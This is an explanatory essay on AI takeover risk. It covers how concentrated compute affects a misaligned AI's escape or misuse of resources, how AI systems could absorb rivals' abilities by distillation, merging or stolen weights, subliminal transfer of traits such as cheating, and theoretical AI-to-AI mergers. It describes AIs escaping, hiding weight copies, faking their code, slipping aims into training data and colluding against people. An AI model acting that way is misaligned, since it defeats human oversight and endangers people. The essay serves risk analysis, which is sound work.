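### Chip makers and export controls

The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold by all makers. Most chip designers don't manufacture their own chips. According to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. WireScreen sells business data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but few people in the industry would dispute the general picture.

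This dependence gives the United States and its allies a way to restrict who gets chips. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is fast memory, which export controls make hard for Huawei to get. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

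Smuggling finished chips has worked better. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Trade records show some signs of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

Legal sales could make a much larger difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Since an H200 is about as fast as an H100, these exports would add three million H100-equivalents to a total of about two million.

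Export controls keep China further behind, which may mean fewer AI systems competing at the frontier. They also leave fewer independent developers able to challenge the leader.

### What concentration does to control

A misaligned AI could try to escape onto computers elsewhere, or stay where it is and misuse the resources around it. The concentration of computing power makes staying much more attractive. The half of OpenAI's 2025 computing power that went to research came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If an escaped copy obtained $10 million and could rent H100-equivalents at $2.50 an hour each, it could afford about 460 of them for a year, roughly 1/1,900 as many.

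That is still enough to run about 7,000 of Epoch's digital workers, which might be plenty for a serious cyberattack. But it isn't enough to train a successor that could compete with the developer's next model. An escaped AI would have to acquire far more chips before it could take part in an intelligence explosion. An AI that stayed inside could influence it from the start, if it wasn't caught.

An escaped AI might find more compute than the rental example suggests, because more than half of the world's supply was outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Estimates of smuggled compute range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so outsiders can lose track of a very large number of chips. But human smugglers moved those chips, with the help of established businesses and buyers.

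Concentration also affects who could oppose a misaligned AI. With many developers at a similar level, an AI that turned against people would face similarly capable AI systems, some of which might help detect or stop it. At the end of 2025, even OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. If two companies together held 80%, a failure at one would leave only one rival of comparable size. More rivals would help only if their AI systems neither failed in the same way nor cooperated against people, and each extra developer also adds another chance for something to go wrong.

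On the other hand, having fewer sites makes it easier for people to watch the chips and switch them off. Large sites are hard to hide because they need a great deal of power and cooling. Epoch AI, which has no official powers, has used satellite images, building permits and similar evidence to locate 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). A government with inspectors and access to electricity records could do better.

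Smaller sites are a problem for this approach. Epoch has trouble finding those that use less than 100 megawatts. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 90,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023. Switching off the large sites also wouldn't be enough if a person or an AI had already copied the weights to smaller ones. Three of the newest Nvidia chips have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K2.6.

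For now, the companies that rent out chips provide another check. Amazon or Google could cut off Anthropic's compute if its AI got out of control and Anthropic failed to act. But both have a stake in that decision, because they invest in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that they might put their own need for compute first, and it plans to depend on them less by leasing data centres that other partners will run. Much of Google's compute isn't subject to this check, because Google designs the chips, owns the data centres and trains the models. If one of its own systems went wrong, the decision to switch it off would fall mainly to Google or to a government.

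## How one AI system can take in another's abilities

An AI system limited by its own chips might try to gain abilities from other AI systems. People already move abilities between models in four ways: they train a model on another model's outputs, combine the weights of several models, put one model in charge of others, or run a model that somebody else trained. People decide when to do this, and the models often come from one company. The idea of an AI system doing the same to a rival on its own initiative is still conjecture, but today's results give some idea of how much it would gain.

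### Training on another model's outputs

In the strict form of distillation, one model, the student, learns from the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training text supplies only the word "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 1%, which also tells the student which wrong answers are near misses. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

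(1−α) × error on the real text + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the student follows the teacher.

Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model because the companies don't reveal the information it needs, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. Outsiders can only collect the model's answers and train a model on them like any other text, which people usually call distillation too. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes.

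The gains can be large. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to just 3%, so nearly all the gain came from the working. On MATH, a harder set, worked solutions raised the score from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but questions and answers alone raised it to 11%. Because the starting scores were so close to zero, some of the gain may reflect learning how to set out a solution rather than learning new mathematics.

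An AI model that learns from another usually remains less capable than the model it learned from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and for four Qwen models that learned from it. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
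|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests, so one benchmark can make distillation look much more effective than it is. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that some students did worse on some reasoning tasks after distillation than before it.

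Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match a model across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in ordinary training.

Companies with few chips therefore have a strong reason to distill other companies' models, with or without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens their development times.

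Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks distillation is becoming less important. He says a frontier model's answers are useful for getting started in a new subject, but the long trial-and-error training that follows now accounts for more of the final performance. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model than one would expect. Benchmarks can't settle the disagreement because they don't show how much a company learned from a rival and how much it worked out for itself, as SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* concedes.

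### Combining the weights of several models

If two models have the same layout, someone can average them weight by weight. For N models, where each θ (theta) stands for the full list of a model's weights, the formula is

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

Suppose a base model has two weights, 2.0 and 5.0. Training one copy on law changes the first weight to 2.4, and training another copy on medicine changes the second to 4.6. Averaging the two copies gives 2.2 and 4.8, which keeps only half of each change. A variant called task arithmetic instead adds both changes to the base model, giving 2.4 and 4.6, which keeps them in full. But if training on law had raised a weight by 0.4 and training on medicine had lowered the same weight by 0.4, the changes would cancel under either method.

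Merging normally needs models with a common origin, because separately trained networks can do the same thing in different places. For example, a tiny network with two internal units might receive two numbers, x and y, and compute 3x + y. In one training run, the first unit might end up carrying x and the second y, with the network multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 1. In another run, the units and their multipliers might end up the other way round. Both networks give 30 when x is 10 and y is 0. If the two networks are averaged, each unit carries half of x plus half of y, and both multipliers are 2. The merged network therefore computes 2x + 2y, which gives 20 for the same inputs.

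Copies of one base model mostly keep their units in the same positions after further training, so averaging the copies' weights makes sense. For models with separate origins, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that match up the units before averaging. These methods don't help much if the models also differ in size and design, as rival companies' models usually do.

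Even when the merged models come from the same base model, the gains are modest. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to twelve publicly available versions of each of four small base models. Of the six methods they tried, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model that beat the best single version, generally by less than 1% across 16 benchmarks.

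Merging works better as a starting point for distillation than on its own. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one model, for subjects such as instruction following, perception and general reasoning. The original model averaged 70.1 across the six subjects, and the specialists averaged 73.7 when each was tested in its own subject. The team then tried to combine all six skills in one model of the same size. Plain averaging recovered 24% of the specialists' gain, and the best merging method recovered 42%. Starting with the averaged model and then using on-policy distillation, in which the relevant specialist scored each of the model's answers, recovered 97%. The combined model also scored higher than the perception specialist in perception, 62.9 to 61.6.

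Developers now use this approach for models they release. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model. In both cases, though, the developer had split its own model into specialists and then recombined them, which is much easier than absorbing a rival's model.

### Directing other models

One model can also use another's abilities without changing any weights. It splits up a task, sends the parts to other models or tools, and combines the answers. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained a small model with 8 billion weights to do this. The model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5.

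A team can also beat its best member. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) trained a director to coordinate three models with about 8 billion weights each:

| Test | Best single model | Team after one round of training | Team after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.2% | 61.1% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.0% | 69.1% | 94.0% |
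| HumanEval (programming) | 72.4% | 67.0% | 88.4% |

The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models each solve 70% of problems and their failures are unrelated, between them they solve 91%, but if they fail on the same problems, the figure stays at 70%. The director also has to recognise the right answer. After a single round of training, this team did worse than its best member on all three tests. More capable directors do better. In *E³-Orch* (2026), replacing a director of 3 billion weights with one of 7 billion improved results on every benchmark, including a rise from 15.2% to 20.5% on GAIA, a test of research tasks.

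An AI that directs other models has their abilities only while it can use them. The company that runs those models can cut off access, and the models may refuse a request or give bad answers. The directing AI could make some of the gains permanent by saving the team's best work and training on it, which would be distillation again.

### Obtaining another model's weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model, retrain it, study its internal workings, and read off the probabilities that strict distillation needs. But the weights don't include the training data or the programs that produced the model. A system that runs a rival's weights next to its own still has two separate models. To combine their abilities, it would have to distil them into one model, merge them if they share an origin, or have one direct the other.

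Much of this can be done without theft, because some developers publish their models' weights. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Stealing the best closed model on the market would therefore put a thief only about four months ahead of people using open models, though stealing an unreleased model could be worth more. In a response to the scenario *AI 2027*, Gatlen argues that because the lead would be so short, China might not risk exposing its spies in an early theft and might save them for stealing a much more powerful model.

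The incentive to take another system's abilities would grow during an intelligence explosion. If three years of progress at today's pace happened in one year, a four-month lead would equal a year of today's progress. Developers would therefore need their best security when research was moving fastest.

### Do aims travel with abilities?

A system that runs another's weights also gets whatever aims they contain. Distillation looks more selective, since the student learns only from the outputs it receives. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student could pick up a teacher's traits from outputs that seemed to have nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely follow in their own experiments:

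1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student's answer was sometimes "cats." Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a small Qwen model. In one of Nief and colleagues' versions of the experiment, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

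In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to come from the same base model. A love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument about shared starting weights. The teacher is the base model plus a small change that slightly affects everything it writes, including its numbers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to produce those numbers, its weights tend to change in the same direction as the teacher's did, so it picks up the love of owls too. In a model with different starting weights, as in the example of the swapped units, training on the same numbers changes weights that do different jobs.

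Later work found that traits can also pass between models with different starting weights, but much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students and counted those that preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, 19% passed, and their preference typically rose by 0.8 points.

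The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of the small add-on that researchers often train to save compute. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training, with the figure for wolves falling from 50% to 13%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights, at least in a very small model, so the add-on can't be the whole explanation.

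More serious traits than a love of owls can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board, and had it generate lists of numbers. Students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without this training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, did so 23.5% of the time, and never for men's names. Abilities can pass in the same way. One teacher scored 95% at counting letters, and a student trained on its answers unrelated to counting letters improved from 27% to 60% at the task.

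These experiments use stand-ins for the traits that worry people most, such as scheming or secret loyalties, because Dubiński and colleagues consider those traits too hard to produce and measure reliably. Nobody knows yet whether a long-range aim would pass as easily as a habit of cheating at chess. Filtering the data or having the student write all the text may not be enough to prevent the transfer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour transferred even when the teacher only scored what the student wrote.

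The danger is greatest inside a single company, where models often share a base model and train on one another's outputs. One misaligned model could pass its traits to the others through data that looks harmless. This kind of transfer is weak between rival companies' models when they have different bases, but a model trained on another's outputs can still copy the traits that are visible in them. Lambert says that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude because they have trained on Claude's text.

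A model can gain another's abilities without its good conduct. Anthropic warns that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Developers can also draw abilities and good conduct from separate models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert model for reasoning and long tasks and another for helpfulness and safety, then distilling both into one student model.

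An AI that wanted to protect its own goals would therefore have a reason to be careful about what it absorbed. Training on a closely related model would pose the greatest risk to those goals. Running a rival's weights as a subordinate would leave the AI's own weights unchanged, but the subordinate would be a capable assistant with its own aims. Gatlen doubts that the AI could simply remove those aims, because a model's values are intertwined with the rest of its network.

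### Does absorption help the leader or the follower?

The most important case for the catastrophe scenario is a leading system that absorbs a weaker one and pulls further ahead. Lu and Liu tested a small version of this by training the same student, with 1.7 billion weights, with each of 24 different teachers. A teacher that was both smaller and less trained than the student raised the student's benchmark scores by 1.3%. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, but a different random starting point, raised them by 1.5%. In both cases α was 0.2, so the student still learned mostly from real text. The largest gain, 4.3%, came from a teacher of the student's size with six times as much training. A teacher with that same amount of training but nearly five times the student's size raised them by only 2.8%.

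A leader that simply imitated a weaker system would get worse. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid this by comparing two weak models, one of which is better at a particular skill, and training the strong model only on the difference between them. This might let a leader gain a skill it lacked without copying the weaker system's faults.

The leader stands to gain most when the other system has different strengths. The team of three models beat its best member by 16 points in programming, and the model built from six specialists nearly matched all six. Leading developers train their models on much the same text and compete on the same benchmarks, so their models' strengths probably overlap more than those of specialists trained to differ.

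Followers gain far more from distillation, because even a small fraction of a much better model's ability is a large improvement for them. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of the compute, and a leading company can keep its best models to itself. As long as companies sell access to their best models, distillation narrows the gap in ability between competitors, which works against consolidation. A leading AI system that took over a rival would probably gain more from the rival's chips, and from having one less opponent, than from the rival's abilities.

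## Merger by agreement between AI systems

An AI system might gain a rival's chips by agreeing to combine with it instead of seizing them. Wei Dai's argument about ever larger firms concerned AI systems that already share one set of goals. Years earlier, Dai had asked what systems with different goals would do.

Dai (2008) began a mailing list message, *trade or merge?*, with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners have to keep checking that managers and staff aren't just serving themselves.

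Two AI systems might avoid both problems by building a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their aims, then giving it everything they knew and owned. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a joint successor of this kind, called Consensus-1.

No AI systems have ever agreed to merge. The argument for expecting them to is theoretical, and much of it comes from economics and the study of war.

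### Why a deal can beat a fight

Suppose systems A and B want the same resources for different purposes, and A would win a conflict with probability 0.6. The conflict would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. If each system values resources in proportion to how much it gets, fighting is worth 48% of the original total to A (0.6 × 80%) and 32% to B (0.4 × 80%).

A therefore gains from any deal that gives it more than 48% of the resources, and B gains from any deal that leaves it more than 32%. Any split that gives A between 48% and 68% is better for both systems than fighting. This range is 20 points wide because a fight would destroy 20% of the resources.

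The range of splits that both systems prefer to fighting is wider if extra resources matter less to a system the more it already has. Suppose each system values its share at the square root of its size, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much. A would then accept a guaranteed share as low as 28.8% instead of fighting, and B would accept as little as 12.8%, so both would prefer any split that gave A between 28.8% and 87.2%.

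War has other disadvantages. LessWrong's *value handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips meets an alien AI whose goal is to make thumbtacks. If they fought, each would have to spend resources on weapons instead of on its goal, and even the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party.

Human states face similar choices and still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach it: they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they can't commit to keeping the agreement.

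Either problem could ruin the deal between A and B. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. A then wants at least 64% of the resources and B wants at least 48%, which adds up to 112%, so no split satisfies both.

Suppose A and B agree that A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and they decide to draw lots at the same odds instead, with the winner taking everything. If A can still attack after losing the draw, B's overall chance of ending up with nothing rises from 60% to 84%, so B has no reason to accept the draw unless something forces A to respect the result.

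A merger is meant to solve the commitment problem. Once the successor holds all the chips and weapons, A and B have nothing left to attack with. They might do it like this:

1. They agree on how much weight the successor will give to each system's aims.
2. They build the successor in a place that both can watch.
3. Each checks that the successor will pursue the agreed aims.
4. They transfer their resources to it, a little at a time, and then shut themselves down.

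Dai also considered systems that can't build a joint successor but can change their own aims. They could all adopt the same combined aims, perhaps with a trusted third party verifying the change. This might not produce a singleton, because the last two groups would have no third party left to trust.

### Adding up two sets of aims

Dai's proposal assumes that each system has a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the system chooses the action with the highest average, or *expected*, utility. If w is the weight on A's aims, the successor's utility function is

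w × A's utility + (1−w) × B's utility

A theorem in economics gives the reason for adding the two utilities instead of multiplying them or protecting whichever is lower. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered a group that ranks gambles by expected utility, as does each of its members. Suppose the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, and prefers one whenever some member prefers it and nobody objects. Then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

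Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and coconuts are the fruit that both like least. Let the group give a value of zero to the outcome where both get coconuts, and compare two ways of tossing a coin:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts.
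- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both cases, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither of them cares which case they get, so the group can't care either. The value of pleasing both must therefore equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, so A and B would have to settle them by bargaining. They can't set the weights equal to the resource split they want. Suppose both value resources linearly and w is 0.55. Each unit of resources then adds 0.55 to the total if it goes to A and only 0.45 if it goes to B, so the successor gives everything to A. B expected 32% from fighting, so it refuses to merge.

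If each system's value grows with the square root of the resources devoted to its goals, the successor divides the resources between them. Each additional unit given to one side adds less value than the last, so the weighted sum is highest when A's share is w² / (w² + (1−w)²), where w is the weight on A's values and 1−w is the weight on the other system's.

| Weight on A's aims | A's share with linear values | A's share with square-root values |
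|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.50 | any split is equally good | 50% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 84% |

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests curving the utility functions slightly. This works in principle, but the weights then have to be very precise. For example, if each system values a share x at x − 0.01x², all the possible splits correspond to weights between about 0.495 and 0.505.

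### Why rational systems might refuse to merge

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai found a deeper version of this difficulty, described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008). Dai imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or each convert half of the universe.

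A successor that added the two utilities with equal weight would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If it had an 81% chance of making enough paperclips and an 80% chance of making enough staples, it would make only paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. If the successor instead tossed a coin to choose between the goals, each AI would have about a 40% chance of success, which might well be better than a war. But a conventionally rational successor wouldn't toss the coin, because under standard decision theory a gamble can't be better than the best of its possible outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into one that is "irrational" by the usual definition.

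Two AIs could toss a coin before building their successor and give all the weight to the winner's goals, but the loser could then back out and fight. To prevent this, the successor has to control the resources before anyone knows the result, and it has to follow the coin toss even when one goal looks slightly more promising. The two AIs can probably build such a successor, but not just by adding up their utility functions.

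Dai's other example involves two AIs with different beliefs. They find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the best other use of a dollar is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, from trying its own guess, so both try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of only 0.45. It would expect 1.35 from an attempt, which is less than 2, so it would not try. The original AIs each expect to do better alone, so they refuse to merge.

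### Systems with different beliefs

Critch later worked out what a jointly built machine should do when its owners disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

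If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet, but a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. Whatever the cake's colour, such a robot gives Bob all of it if Alice's weight is below a third, cuts it in half if her weight is between a third and two thirds, and gives Alice all of it if her weight is above two thirds.

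Critch's result says which rule to use instead. A deal is *Pareto-optimal* if no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. To keep to such a deal, the machine must always choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

Here w_A is Alice's starting weight, and E_A is the utility she would expect from the action, given her own beliefs and everything the machine has seen. P_A is the probability her original beliefs gave to what the machine has seen. Bob's terms are defined the same way. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's term is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so her aims then count for nine times as much as his. After a second prediction with the same odds and outcome, they would count for 81 times as much.

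If both sides have the same beliefs, P_A always equals P_B, and the rule becomes Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they disagree, influence shifts toward the side that predicts better. The rule also offers a solution to Dai's safe problem. A successor could try both guesses and use the contents for whichever original AI was right. Each AI, judging by its own beliefs, would again expect 2.7.

After a few years, a merged system that began by serving two sets of aims equally could be serving one of them almost exclusively. Both original systems would have agreed in advance to terms that allowed this, because each expected to be the better forecaster.

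Critch lists several problems the result leaves unsolved. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off. The rule doesn't account for what each side could get without an agreement. It also assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. In practice, Alice might think Bob had seen something important and offer him more weight in exchange for the information. Either side might also lie about its beliefs or its alternatives to get a better deal.

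### Aims that nobody has written down

The mathematics requires utility functions, and neural networks aren't built with them. Whatever aims a trained model has are spread across its weights and mixed up with everything else it has learned, so two such models can't add their aims together.

Dai returned to mergers in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, and answered this objection in the discussion that followed. The systems wouldn't have to write down their utility functions. They might only have to find the parts of their networks that encode those functions, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If these parts are too entangled with the rest of the network, AIs whose aims are separable might outcompete those systems by merging. Dai also expects self-improving systems to end up with some stable representation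 of their values, since that would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in their aims.

These replies work only if many conditions hold. Nobody knows how to find the part of a large model that encodes its aims, or whether such a part exists. Competition between designs could also take much longer than an intelligence explosion. Dai's more modest reply, that two AIs could negotiate and build a successor with compromise values even without utility functions, is stronger. Developers already combine several specialist models into one through distillation, so training a joint successor isn't far-fetched.

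The difficulty is knowing what aims the training has produced, which is the same problem people now have with AI. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that AIs could get nearly all the benefits of cooperation without solving this problem. That may be true of trade or temporary alliances, where each system keeps its own aims and can leave. It is much less plausible for a merger in Dai's sense, which involves creating a new mind and controlling what it wants. Looser alliances, such as AI agents working together against instructions, therefore look possible much earlier than true mergers.

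### Dividing the gains

In the first example, A and B have 20 points to divide between them. A might insist on getting 67%, and B on giving A only 49%. If both commit to these demands, they fight, even though a deal would have been better for both.

Threats make this worse. Suppose B builds a weapon that would raise the share of resources destroyed in a conflict from a fifth to a half. A now expects only 30% from fighting and B expects 20%, so A's share in a deal could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If they settle on the midpoint, A's share falls from 58% to 55%. B gains three points by making war more destructive, but both will lose much more if the negotiations fail.

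Dai thinks that enforcing agreements is usually a bigger obstacle than bargaining. Large companies are wasteful, for example, because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop shirking and scheming. If AIs could enforce their agreements, Dai expects their coordination costs to fall greatly, even if they bargained no better than people. They might also bargain better, because a system that could inspect its own utility function could put it into a formal bargaining rule.

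The systems could also try to bargain over hidden advantages. If A says it has one, B could promise it a larger share, provided that an agreed procedure confirms the claim. But A reveals something just by mentioning the advantage, and the procedure needs a referee that both sides trust, which might be as hard to build as the successor.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) treats disastrous bargaining failure between AIs as a separate danger to humanity. He argues that aligning the systems wouldn't be enough to prevent it, that people can't safely leave the AIs to solve it, and that developers are in a better position to coordinate than the systems that come after them. This concern seems justified even if Dai is right about enforcement, because clever negotiators can still have incompatible demands.

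### Hidden copies and faked code

An AI could break a merger agreement by hiding a copy of its weights on an ordinary hard drive beforehand, or by holding back some of the resources it had promised. It could be harder to catch than a person who breaks a promise, because a person has a body and can't easily hide from the police.

Suppose systems A and B each hold half the resources and have agreed to a 58:42 split. If A hands everything over first and B then keeps its half, B has that half plus 42% of what the successor holds, or 71% of the total instead of the agreed 42%. If they take turns and each hands over a hundredth of its original holdings at a time, B can gain only about 0.3 percentage points by keeping back an instalment. But then the two systems are rivals again over whatever they haven't transferred.

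A hidden copy would be a smaller problem if the handover succeeded, because it would begin with very few chips and face a successor that controlled almost everything. It might still do serious damage, for example by attacking the successor's computers, so the successor would have to keep looking for it. The successor would then be using resources on enforcement indefinitely, which a merger was supposed to avoid in Dai's original argument.

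A system could also deceive others by showing them one program while running another. This is a problem for the common claim that AIs will be able to trust each other because they can show each other their source code. Dai recognised the problem in 2008 and saw it as a reason for systems to merge, because watching the construction of a new AI seemed much easier than proving what an existing one was running.

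For neural networks, watching the successor being built may not be enough. One partner could try to slip its own aims into the successor through harmless-looking training data, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. This trick might fail if the successor didn't share a base model with the cheating partner, but a more capable partner could probably find others that the weaker one wouldn't notice. Systems of roughly equal ability could check each other's work best, and a system far ahead of the rest would have less need to merge.

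### Hanson's doubt

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would be much better than people at coordinating. In *Robin Hanson: Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, he calls it implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge into a single system. He has also argued that coordination depends on many things besides values, so even agents with identical values might coordinate badly.

Dai replied by asking what these other things are, since most real coordination costs seem to come from people having different goals. Dai also offered a broader argument that doesn't depend on merging utility functions. Designers will be able to explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and some of those minds will coordinate far better than people. Because coordination is such a competitive advantage, designers will look for these minds, or competition will favour them.

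Hayek's point about local knowledge is part of the answer to Dai's question, and it applies even to systems with identical values. Cooperation also depends on each side knowing that the other is willing to cooperate.

The broader argument makes it likely that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people do, but it does not make perfect or early coordination likely. Dai accepts that designers might have to trade coordination against other abilities, but does not expect this by default. Coordination could also improve gradually, which would give people time to notice it. Hanson's doubt applies most strongly to a quick merger of every AI into one, but a catastrophe might require only an agreement between two or three leading systems.

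### Where people would stand

Hanson once suggested that people could live with much more capable machines as a retiree lives in a foreign country. The retiree has no special skills to offer and doesn't need the locals to share their values, only to respect their property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they used with people, they would have a reason to uphold those laws, and people could live comfortably on their savings.

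Dai's 2019 post is partly a reply to this. AIs that had merged wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so nothing would oblige them to preserve the laws that protected people. This argument is persuasive if the merger is complete. If many separate AIs remained, they might still need property law, though they could write it so that only AIs could own anything. Rivals have reached such agreements before. The European powers that met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 distrusted one another but agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without any African ruler taking part.

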